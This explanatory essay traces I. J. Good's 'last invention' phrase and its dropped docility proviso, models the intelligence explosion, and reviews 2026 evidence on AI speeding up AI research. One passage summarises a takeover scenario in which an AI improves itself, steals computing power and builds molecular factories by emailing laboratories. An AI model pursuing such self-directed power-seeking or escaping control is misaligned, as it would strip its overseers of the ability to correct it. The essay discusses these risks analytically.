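# "The last invention that man need ever make": I. J. Good's phrase and its afterlife

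## What Good wrote in 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John (I. J.) Good (1916–2009) wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He used the term for a machine that far outdoes human beings at every kind of thinking, which later writers mostly call "superintelligence". He reasoned that such a machine could design machines better than people can, so people would no longer need to invent anything themselves. The phrase has since become a standard quotation in arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could improve itself very fast, though many who quote it leave out the condition.

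In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) said he was the main statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the war, first under Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, and then under two other chiefs. He and Turing were colleagues again after the war at Manchester University. Good lectured in mathematics there and did research on some of the first computers, according to his Guardian obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*.

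Good drafted the paper before 1965, the year usually given for it. He based it on two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles and the other in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963, while consulting for an American defence research institute, and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The paper came out in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, gives the volume's copyright year as 1965 in its record of a reprint, but some writers date the paper to 1966.

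### The famous paragraph

Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must outperform the best human at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin. A program that beats every chess player alive does not qualify, nor does one that outdoes the average person at everything. The definition is based only on performance, so it leaves open how the machine works and whether it has a mind.

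Because the definition covers "all" intellectual activities and designing machines is one of them, an ultraintelligent machine must be far better at it than the best human engineers. Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines", that there would "then unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would end up far behind. He offered no separate argument for the explosion at this point, but cited three of his own earlier works: a book review from 1951, an IBM research report from 1959 in which he had already used the word "explosion", and a chapter on the social implications of AI in an anthology he edited. "Unquestionably" was therefore an expression of Good's confidence, and the references gave no outside support for it.

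Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". He predicted that people would no longer have to invent things, not that they would stop. He had written in the introduction that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", so human designers have to succeed only once.

Good then added a proviso about docility, which applies to the claim about the last invention and not to the intelligence explosion. On his wording, machines would far surpass people whether or not the first one was docile, and docility determines whether people could then safely leave the inventing to them. The proviso also gives the machine an odd role, since the machine itself is supposed to tell people how to control it.

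Good found it curious that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction". It was rarely made, but he was not the first to make it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control. Good thought science fiction sometimes deserved to be taken seriously, and Stanley Kubrick consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew.

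Good responded to a story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that, with new equipment, the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". He therefore had two routes in mind, in which a machine either builds its successor or rebuilds itself.

Both come under what writers now call *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. An *intelligence explosion* is the runaway form of this, where gains compound until machine intelligence is far beyond the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has tried to put Good's idea into economic terms, treating it as a question about growth from "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, because progress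 can continue but slow down if each round of work brings a smaller gain than the one before.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. *Foom* is an informal name for a very fast takeoff, usually one that happens inside a single AI system or project. Good used neither word. His paragraph contains no unit of time, and the "gradually" in his answer to the science fiction story fits a little awkwardly with the word "explosion". The text does not predict a takeoff of days or weeks.

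### The rest of the paper

Good opened the paper with a sentence at least as bold as the famous one: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He never defended this claim at length. He came closest when he said that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that it might solve the social problems it caused as well as the older ones due to "microbes and men". His opening worry was that humanity might have to do without the machine or get it too late, which is the reverse of what a reader who knows only the docility clause might expect.

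He was not certain that the outcome would be good. In the section with the famous paragraph, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", Good asked whether such an expensive machine would be worth building. He borrowed an estimate by C. F. Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Using this sum as a unit, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the figure might be a loss. He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent one once it was obsolete. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds, in funding, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

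In the meantime, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the human supplying imagination. He thought the achievements of these partnerships would probably attract large grants by about 1980.

All this takes up about four pages. The paper runs from page 31 to the references on page 83, and pages 37 to 78 cover communication, recall, meaning and the brain. The longest section, at twenty pages, develops a theory of how the brain holds ideas. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that become active together. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. When an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for a few seconds. They serve as a very short-term memory and make related assemblies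 more likely to fire next.

He used the theory to say what meaning might physically be. Suppose a person hears a statement S from someone they have no reason to doubt, and let A be any assembly that might become dominant next. As a first approximation, Good represented the meaning of S by the values, for every possible A, of

log [ P(A, given S) / P(A, given not-S) ],

where both probabilities also take into account the person's preceding train of thought and present frame of mind. A large positive value means that hearing S makes that next thought much more likely than hearing the denial of S would. The meaning of the denial has the same values with the sign reversed. Meaning, on this account, lies in what a statement tends to make its hearer think next.

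Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to save storage by storing meanings instead of separate wordings. If people could express every proposition in a hundred different ways, he reasoned, a brain that stored each wording separately would need a hundred times the storage for the propositions and 10,000 times the storage for the associations between pairs of them. He used much of the paper to argue that designers of such a machine should care about semantics, and included the famous paragraph to explain why anyone would want the machine, which probably accounts for the paragraph's brevity. Good described the whole work as speculative, wondered at one point whether some whales might be ultraintelligent, and promised no blueprint.

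### The closing version and its forecast

Good returned to the phrase some forty-five pages later, in his conclusions, which he introduced as mainly his own opinions. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that the machine would be "the last invention that man need make", because an intelligence explosion would follow. He added that this would transform society in an unimaginable way.

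The closing version omits the proviso about docility and turns a conditional into a prediction. On page 33 Good considered what would follow if such a machine existed; in the conclusions he gave better than even odds that it would exist by the end of the century and would be the last necessary invention. If the earlier condition still held, those odds had to cover the machine's docility as well, and he did not say how likely he thought that was. He may have been abbreviating, since nothing in the conclusions withdraws the condition. But the two wordings make different claims, and a person can quote the second accurately without seeing the word "docile". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, printed the two one after the other in *Technological Singularity*, which makes the difference easy to see.

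Good's date was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. It was one of several dates he gave, all of which have now passed. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the others in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the explosive development, at a cost that works out to roughly 500 million dollars by his central estimate. By 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years.

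Such optimism was common at the time. Muehlhauser places the peak of hype about AI between 1956 and 1973, and quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. Even so, Good was among the more optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Good's dates were for a more capable machine than the one in the survey, one that far surpassed any human.

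Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use "vast artificial neural circuitry". By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and all of them can work at once. He thought computers might come to send pulses a million times faster than the brain does, but he doubted that speed alone would make up for the brain's parallelism, so he expected the machine to be "ultraparallel". He allowed that more reliable components might make such parallelism unnecessary.

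He also expected such a network to learn meanings through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, so that its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks running on highly parallel chips. They learn language from examples, and reinforcement is part of their training. Their builders did not need to write out a complete theory of meaning. Good was less accurate about the engineering details. He proposed connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with each pair tuned to a shared frequency and the accuracy of the tuning representing the strength of the connection.

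## How later writers have quoted and changed the phrase

In December 1968 the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who had written *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Kubrick, published his essay *The Mind of the Machine* in Playboy. He quoted Good as writing that "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make". The words "need make" match the version of the line at the end of Good's paper, which has no proviso, but the start of the sentence is closer to the famous paragraph. Clarke gave no source. He may have combined the two versions or found the line elsewhere in Good's writing.

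Clarke also quoted Good's warning that "If we build an ultraintelligent machine, we will be playing with fire". Good had added that people had played with fire before, and that it had helped keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He also softened Good's opening claim that human survival "depends" on the machine, writing that it "may depend" on it.

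"Need is the operative word here," Clarke wrote. Almost everyone who had ever lived had acted out of necessity, and he thought the machine would end that and force people to ask what their lives were for. He imagined a society organised around "full unemployment", where boredom had replaced war and hunger as the great enemy. He therefore used the quotation to argue about work and purpose more than about AI. Unlike Good, Clarke also commented on speed, expecting the explosion within a very few generations of computers, each of which might by then last only a few months.

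### Quoting Good for the intelligence explosion

Writers on AI have mostly quoted the phrase as the last line of the famous paragraph, which they use to introduce the intelligence explosion. Vinge quoted it this way in *Technological Singularity* in 1993, where he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wanted to show that others had seen it coming. He first cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but he suspected that von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind. Good's idea was closer to Vinge's because it described a runaway process driven by superhuman intellect. Vinge joined the famous paragraph to the closing version with an ellipsis and kept the proviso, although he thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences.

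The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treats Good as a forerunner in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of superintelligent machines. In an extract on the reading site Bookmate, he suggests that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. He quotes the paragraph, including the proviso, and already calls it "oft-quoted".

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, used Good's paragraph to support a forecast in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They opened with the paragraph, ending the quotation at "need ever make", and argued that an explosion was very likely, "as I.J. Good predicted". They took Good to mean that a human-level AGI would probably become far more than human in a short time. Good's paragraph does not mention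 a short time, and his machine starts well above the human level. It has therefore surpassed its designers by definition, which a human-level AGI would still have to do. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves allowed that even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level would be "an explosion of sorts".

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ended the quotation at the same place. He then remarked that many people had gone on "to question Good's unquestionable", and used the paragraph to state the thesis he meant to analyse. He addressed the subject of the proviso separately, in a footnote saying that whether an AI's rise to great power was good or bad would depend strictly on its goals.

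Leaving out the proviso does little harm to an argument of this kind, because the proviso never applied to the explosion. A writer who cares only about the explosion can drop the whole sentence, and some now do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Good for runaway growth and the term "intelligence explosion", and places him at the start of a line of thought that leads to recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits him with the milder idea that capable machines could "help design" more capable successors. It adds that the feedback can run through a whole research effort of people, AI agents and computers, without any single program rewriting itself.

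Quoting "the last invention" without the condition is misleading because it makes Good seem to have promised something he said would hold only if the machine were docile.

### Barrat's complaint

In his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat objected to how Good's phrase is usually quoted. He wrote that the famous paragraph rightly turns up in books and papers on the subject, but that two ideas "almost always get left out", the paper's opening sentence on the survival of man and the proviso. Barrat himself first quoted the paragraph with an ellipsis in place of the proviso, then repeated the sentence in full and emphasized the missing half. In his view, the two omissions conceal what Good intended. Good believed that only better thinking could save humanity, but he also knew that the machine that supplied it might "blow up in our faces". The website io9 published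 the chapter under the headline *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Thirteen years later, the blogger Jeff Kaufman had a similar experience. He wrote in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026) that he had only seen Good's paper cited for a single paragraph.

The phrase also appears well outside the specialist literature. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats of human extinction, used it in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article about the proposal to set up the centre at Cambridge. The blog Rough Type responded to the news of the centre with a post called *The last invention*. The reference sites History of Information and organism.earth quote the phrase in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and *All quotes from Irving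 John Good’s*, respectively.

| Writer | Year | Wording | Proviso kept? | What the quotation supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 1968 | "need make" | No | Machines will free people from necessity |
| Vinge | 1993 | "need ever make", then "need make" | Yes | The idea of a runaway goes back to the 1960s |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | 2011 | "need ever make" | No | An explosion is probable |
| CSER | Undated, about 2012 | Paraphrase: mankind "will ever make" | No | Extinction risks deserve a research centre |
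| Rough Type | Undated, about 2012 | "last invention" only | Yes | Hope about AI has turned to dread |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | "need ever make" | No | A statement of the explosion thesis |
| Barrat | 2013 | "need ever make" | Cut, then restored | Good saw the danger |
| Bostrom | 2014 | "need ever make" | Yes | Good may have been first to describe the scenario |
| Kaufman | 2026 | "need ever make" | Yes | AI development is recklessly fast |
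| History of Information | Undated | "need ever make" | No | Good originated the idea of the singularity |
| organism.earth | Undated | "need ever make" and "need make" | No | A collection of Good's sayings |

Of the ten writers other than Barrat, four keep the proviso and six leave it out. "Almost always" overstates how often these ten omit it, though they are too few to show how common the omission is. It is slightly more accurate for the writers before Barrat's book came out, two of whom, out of six, kept the proviso, counting Yudkowsky's paper from the same year as the book.

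Four of the six omissions are certainly cuts, because Loosemore and Goertzel, Yudkowsky and the two reference sites all reproduce the famous paragraph but put a full stop where Good had a comma. Many editors permit this without an ellipsis if a complete sentence remains, but the reader then can't tell that Good's sentence continued. The page on organism.earth also correctly lists the closing version, so a visitor can read the phrase there twice without seeing the word "docile".

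The evidence that Clarke and CSER dropped Good's proviso is weaker. CSER reports that Good expected someone to build the machine in the near future, that it would be the last invention, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Good's conclusions make these points in the same order, without a proviso. If CSER was summarizing the conclusions and Clarke was quoting from them, neither left a proviso out. CSER does wrongly say that Good wrote the paper for New Scientist. According to Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, the magazine published a different article by Good, "Logic of Man and Machine", in 1965. This may have caused the mistake.

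The opening sentence of Good's paper has received more attention than Barrat thought, at least from popular writers. Clarke, CSER and Rough Type all mention it, and organism.earth puts it at the top of its list. *Musing On AI From 1964* (Williams, 2026), which introduced the paper to readers of the technology site Hackaday, led with that sentence rather than the famous paragraph. Vinge, Loosemore and Goertzel, and Yudkowsky introduce Good through the paragraph alone, so Barrat's complaint applies best to people who argue about the intelligence explosion professionally.

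Writers who do notice the sentence tend to supply a reason for it. Rough Type describes Good as "writing in the shadow of the bomb". Barrat lists the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and Kaufman thinks Good feared that people would otherwise kill themselves off. Good never spelled this out, but it is a reasonable guess, since he gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

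### From "need" to "will" and "final"

Good's word "need" leaves people free to go on inventing because they enjoy it. Clarke made a similar point about chess. He predicted that people would keep playing once all the grandmasters were electronic, and that they would set up new categories and play better chess among themselves.

CSER changed the verb in its paraphrase, calling the machine the last invention that mankind "will ever make", which is a prediction that people will stop inventing. Good wrote in his conclusions that the machine "will be the last invention that man need make", where "will" describes the machine and "need" describes the people. The change could have come from dropping "need" and applying "will" to the people instead. But the new claim would also require showing that people will lose the wish or the means to invent, or will no longer be around. The io9 headline over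 Barrat's chapter drops "need" as well, although it softens the prediction with "may".

The full title of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, plays on Good's phrase rather than quoting it. In the title, inventing appears to stop because the human era ends, which is very different from what Good wrote. Inside the book, Barrat explains "need" much as Good meant it: after the explosion, "man wouldn't have to invent anything else", because machines would meet all his needs.

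Rough Type concluded that people who imagine their last invention now "sense not our deliverance but our demise", and that this may reveal more about a change in people than about a change in the future. However, the post makes Good seem more optimistic than he was. It treats his proviso as a quick aside and reports that he thought the bad outcome unlikely, although he gave no odds.

The dark reading began before the 2010s. In the 1968 essay, Clarke asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines. He noted that zero is a possible answer to many equations, and thought the number would probably be very low. He expressed this fear in the same essay that used the word "need", so the history is not a simple change from hope to fear. The later titles brought the fear to readers who would never see Good's sentence.

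### The phrase in late 2026

On October 30, 2026, the Live Science article *Could AI ever build itself?* reported on researchers in China who were studying what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans". They meant a system that could create its own successors. In a September 10 paper, they had proposed five levels of self-improvement. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems take over more of it at the higher ones. The researchers are interested partly because they hope self-improving systems could help with the rising cost of developing new models.

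Their phrase resembles Good's but covers only the building of AI, which people could hand over and still invent medicines or bridges. It also requires less of the machine, which must be able to produce a better successor but need not surpass every human at every intellectual activity. The closest match in Good's paper is his remark that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Like CSER's paraphrase, the researchers' phrase describes what people stop doing and leaves open whether they could safely stop.

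Kaufman posted his essay two weeks later, on November 15, the day after he had been at a protest for AI regulation. He cited a new estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that an intelligence explosion would begin in 2027. He quoted Good's paragraph with the proviso and concluded that people have to get the invention right, because "Making our 'last invention' relinquishes our influence over the future". In this reading, the invention is last because nobody can count on a later one to correct it. He thought that disastrous mistakes were likely at the current pace, and that "completely irresponsible" was about the right description of it.

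Kaufman then spent a morning reading the whole paper, which few people who quote the paragraph seem to do. He discussed it with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest AI models on the market, and left the more technical ideas to an appendix that Claude wrote. He was struck by the paper's first sentence, which he said "reads very differently now". Good had wanted the machine built early, whereas Kaufman had just been out in the street asking for its development to be slowed down.

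## Whether "the last invention" follows from the argument

Good concluded from his definition that machine intelligence would explode and that people would no longer need to invent. He presented the second conclusion as a result of the explosion, but it doesn't depend on one. If someone built a machine that far outdid every human at every intellectual activity, and neither people nor the machine ever managed to build a better one, there would be no explosion. The machine would still be a better inventor than any person, and people could leave the inventing to it. The explosion affects how fast and how far machines pull ahead of people.

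The whole argument has four premises:

1. Inventing is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all such activities far surpasses them at inventing.
2. The machines can do enough inventing to make human inventors unnecessary.
3. People who can build a machine of ordinary human intelligence can get from there to an ultraintelligent one.
4. Each generation of machines can design a better one, and the gains do not shrink so quickly that growth slows down.

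Only the explosion needs premise 4.

### Ability and need

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Even if much invention is tinkering, in which a person builds a prototype and watches it fail, a machine could direct the tinkering and leave the handiwork to people or robots.

Premise 2 requires more, because being the best inventor does not make everyone else's inventions worthless. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine can produce a thousand useful inventions a year and the world could use five thousand. The machine would do better than people at any of them, but it could not produce the other four thousand, so people would still have good reason to work on those. Good expected the price of the first machine to be "exceedingly high", which suggests there would be few of them at first.

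Only a shortage of machines, or of the computing power to run them, would make human inventors necessary. Other shortages would just slow invention down. A machine that designs a drug must wait for trial results, and one that designs an engine needs metal and a test bench, but human inventors have to wait for the same things. If laboratory time is scarce, that is a reason to give it to the better inventor.

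An intelligence explosion could end this shortage, since later machines might design cheaper ones, but copying the first machine might be enough. AI companies already run many copies of each trained model. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore probably become the last necessary invention some time after it started work, once enough copies were running.

### From human level to far beyond it

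Good's definition describes a machine already far above the human level, but not how anyone would get there. He came closest to an answer in a reply to B. V. Bowden, the editor of an early popular book on computers. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost".

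This is the weakest part of the argument. Good gave no reason for the figure and did not say what the extra money would buy. Doubling the budget might pay for two machines of ordinary intellect, or for one that thinks twice as fast. Two ordinary physicists do not far surpass Einstein, and an ordinary physicist who works twice as fast mostly reaches ordinary results sooner. The intelligence explosion, which Good thought Bowden had overlooked, cannot explain how people get the first ultraintelligent machine, because in Good's paragraph the explosion begins with one. It could explain this only if machines of ordinary intellect could already improve themselves faster than their human designers could improve them, and Good did not argue for that.

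Running many copies of an AI offers a better route to superintelligence than doubling a budget. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published "From AGI to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), a report by a team that included co-founder Shane Legg. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the report's central claim is that superintelligence could arrive even if no individual model surpassed the human level, as long as computing power kept growing. A thousand copies that multiply tenfold every year become a hundred million after five years. By the report's account, they would together amount to a superintelligence if they also shared what they know and thought a hundred times faster than people. The report also lists six obstacles.

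A hundred million tireless engineers would very likely out-invent any one person, and they would also remove the shortage of machines. It is less clear that they would far surpass the best human at *every* intellectual activity, because some work does not divide well. For example, many competent poets working together do not equal a great one. This route supports the claim about the last invention better than it supports Good's full definition.

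### Which machine is the "first"

Good wrote about "the first ultraintelligent machine" as if it would be obvious which machine that was. In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson gave very different accounts of how such a machine would arrive.

In Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion, one system is the first to make lasting gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more computing power. By the time the easy improvements run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build its own molecular factories. This first system gets so far ahead that the second hardly matters.

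The gradual view has no such moment. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, which as a whole produces most progress in AI. The earliest AIs are expensive and do a small share of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper, they do more of it, and growth speeds up smoothly. Human inventing would lose its value in one field after another, and historians might later disagree about which machine was the first ultraintelligent one.

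The gradual view still involves enormous change. Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. The two men disagree mainly about whether the gains build up inside one project or spread across many. Both could accept that people would eventually have no need to invent.

### A model of the explosion

Premise 4 depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. This was slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example, which he does not offer as evidence about AI,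 shows that the speed of growth depends on the delay between rounds as well as on the return from each. The delays are short for an AI that can improve its own software and long for one that needs new chip factories.

A simple model makes the role of the returns exact. Let C be the capability of AI and R the total research done so far. Suppose that

C = R^r, and research per month is proportional to C.

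The exponent r measures how strongly C grows with total research, R. To double C, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI does it twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
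|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 40 months |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12 | About 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12, 14.3, 17 | About 25 years |

With r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would take about 41 months in total. Infinite capability is impossible, so something must break the pattern before then, but the model doesn't show what will break it or when. With r = 0.8, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. This growth would still meet the loose standard of Loosemore and Goertzel, who were willing to count a thousandfold gain over a century. Good's "unquestionably" amounts to assuming that r is above 1. Some economists' models do have this result. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*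 that some of them compress many years of progress into months.

The model assumes that better AI speeds up all of the research. Suppose instead that a fifth of the work, such as waiting for long experiments to finish, cannot go any faster. If AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s).

If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole 3.6 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes the whole 4.8 times as fast. The limit is five times. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong applies the same reasoning to programming. If people spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

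With a limit of this kind, an explosion could also begin and then settle into ordinary growth. Once research reaches five times its old speed, it gets no faster, and each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, whatever the value of r. With r = 2, each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the one before.

How much this matters depends on whether the slow fifth stays slow. Yudkowsky points out that an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is holding it up, unlike a heap of uranium, which does not try to push a control rod back out. Researchers, human or artificial, might replace a long experiment with several short ones, or learn to predict its result. But some delays would be hard to avoid, and a few are enough to keep the total speed-up modest.

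### Objections to the explosion

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilization full of tools and books as well as a brain, so the surroundings of a better brain would still limit it. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress looks steady despite enormous growth in the number of scientists.

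Yudkowsky had answered much of this four years earlier. He argued that people could never use agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. The history of science therefore shows what happens when researchers get better tools but keep the same brains. This weakens Chollet's comparison, but it does not show that r is above 1 for researchers who can improve their own minds.

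In *The Intelligence Explosion Revisited*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg draw a related distinction between intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, and *techne*, the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other technology. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while human techne has grown enormously. Jebari and Lundborg think progress beyond the human level would be slow if machines also have to build up techne. But a new machine could start from what people have already written and built. And because Good defined his machine by its performance, it must already have whatever techne it needs. The objection therefore applies to the process of developing such a machine and doesn't affect the claim that it would be the last invention.

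In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on diminishing returns. He cites, for example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that continuing to double computer chip density at a regular pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the model above, this evidence points to an r above 1, though it looks like proof that r is below 1. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of research effort came with nearly five doublings of density, which would make r about 5. Research can get much harder and still produce explosive growth if each advance is large enough.

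Chip density is not the same as research ability, however, and Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in what computers can do. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, in which an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. In base 10, a million units of work return six. Adding those six to the original million still returns almost exactly six, so the process stalls at once. He calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

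The philosopher David Chalmers, who has defended Good's argument, makes the opposite assumption, which he calls the "proportionality thesis" in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Chalmers finds this plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing's brain was not so different from the average one, but he helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing of importance. The example shows that better researchers can achieve much more on the same problems. But r also depends on how quickly the problems get harder once the easy ones are gone. The example does not show that rate, which is the subject of Thorstad's evidence.

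### The evidence in late 2026

AI now does part of the work of building AI, so premise 4 is no longer purely theoretical. The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data for about 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR studied computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and results from released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

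METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

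Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend from well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, to "messy" work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave the same warning about an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI ability, which seemed to begin in 2024 with reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore raise the pace without any runaway process.

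The doubling alone does not show whether r is above 1. The early part of an explosion would produce it, but so would AI that completely took over half of the research work and could not help with the other half, in which case the pace would double once and then stop rising. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against this second explanation. Outsiders cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

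Google DeepMind's reports are harder to reconcile with runaway growth. In October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than doing that work alone.

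Both statements can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in its progress without making that progress any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen a change since October.

For now the process resembles Hanson's picture in that people and AI systems share the work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The process resembles Yudkowsky's picture in that the gains seem to build up inside a few companies, and they appear there first, in models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one sudden jump, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included.

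The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds largely because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as before. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is much closer to Good's definition, though he specified a machine that was *far* better.

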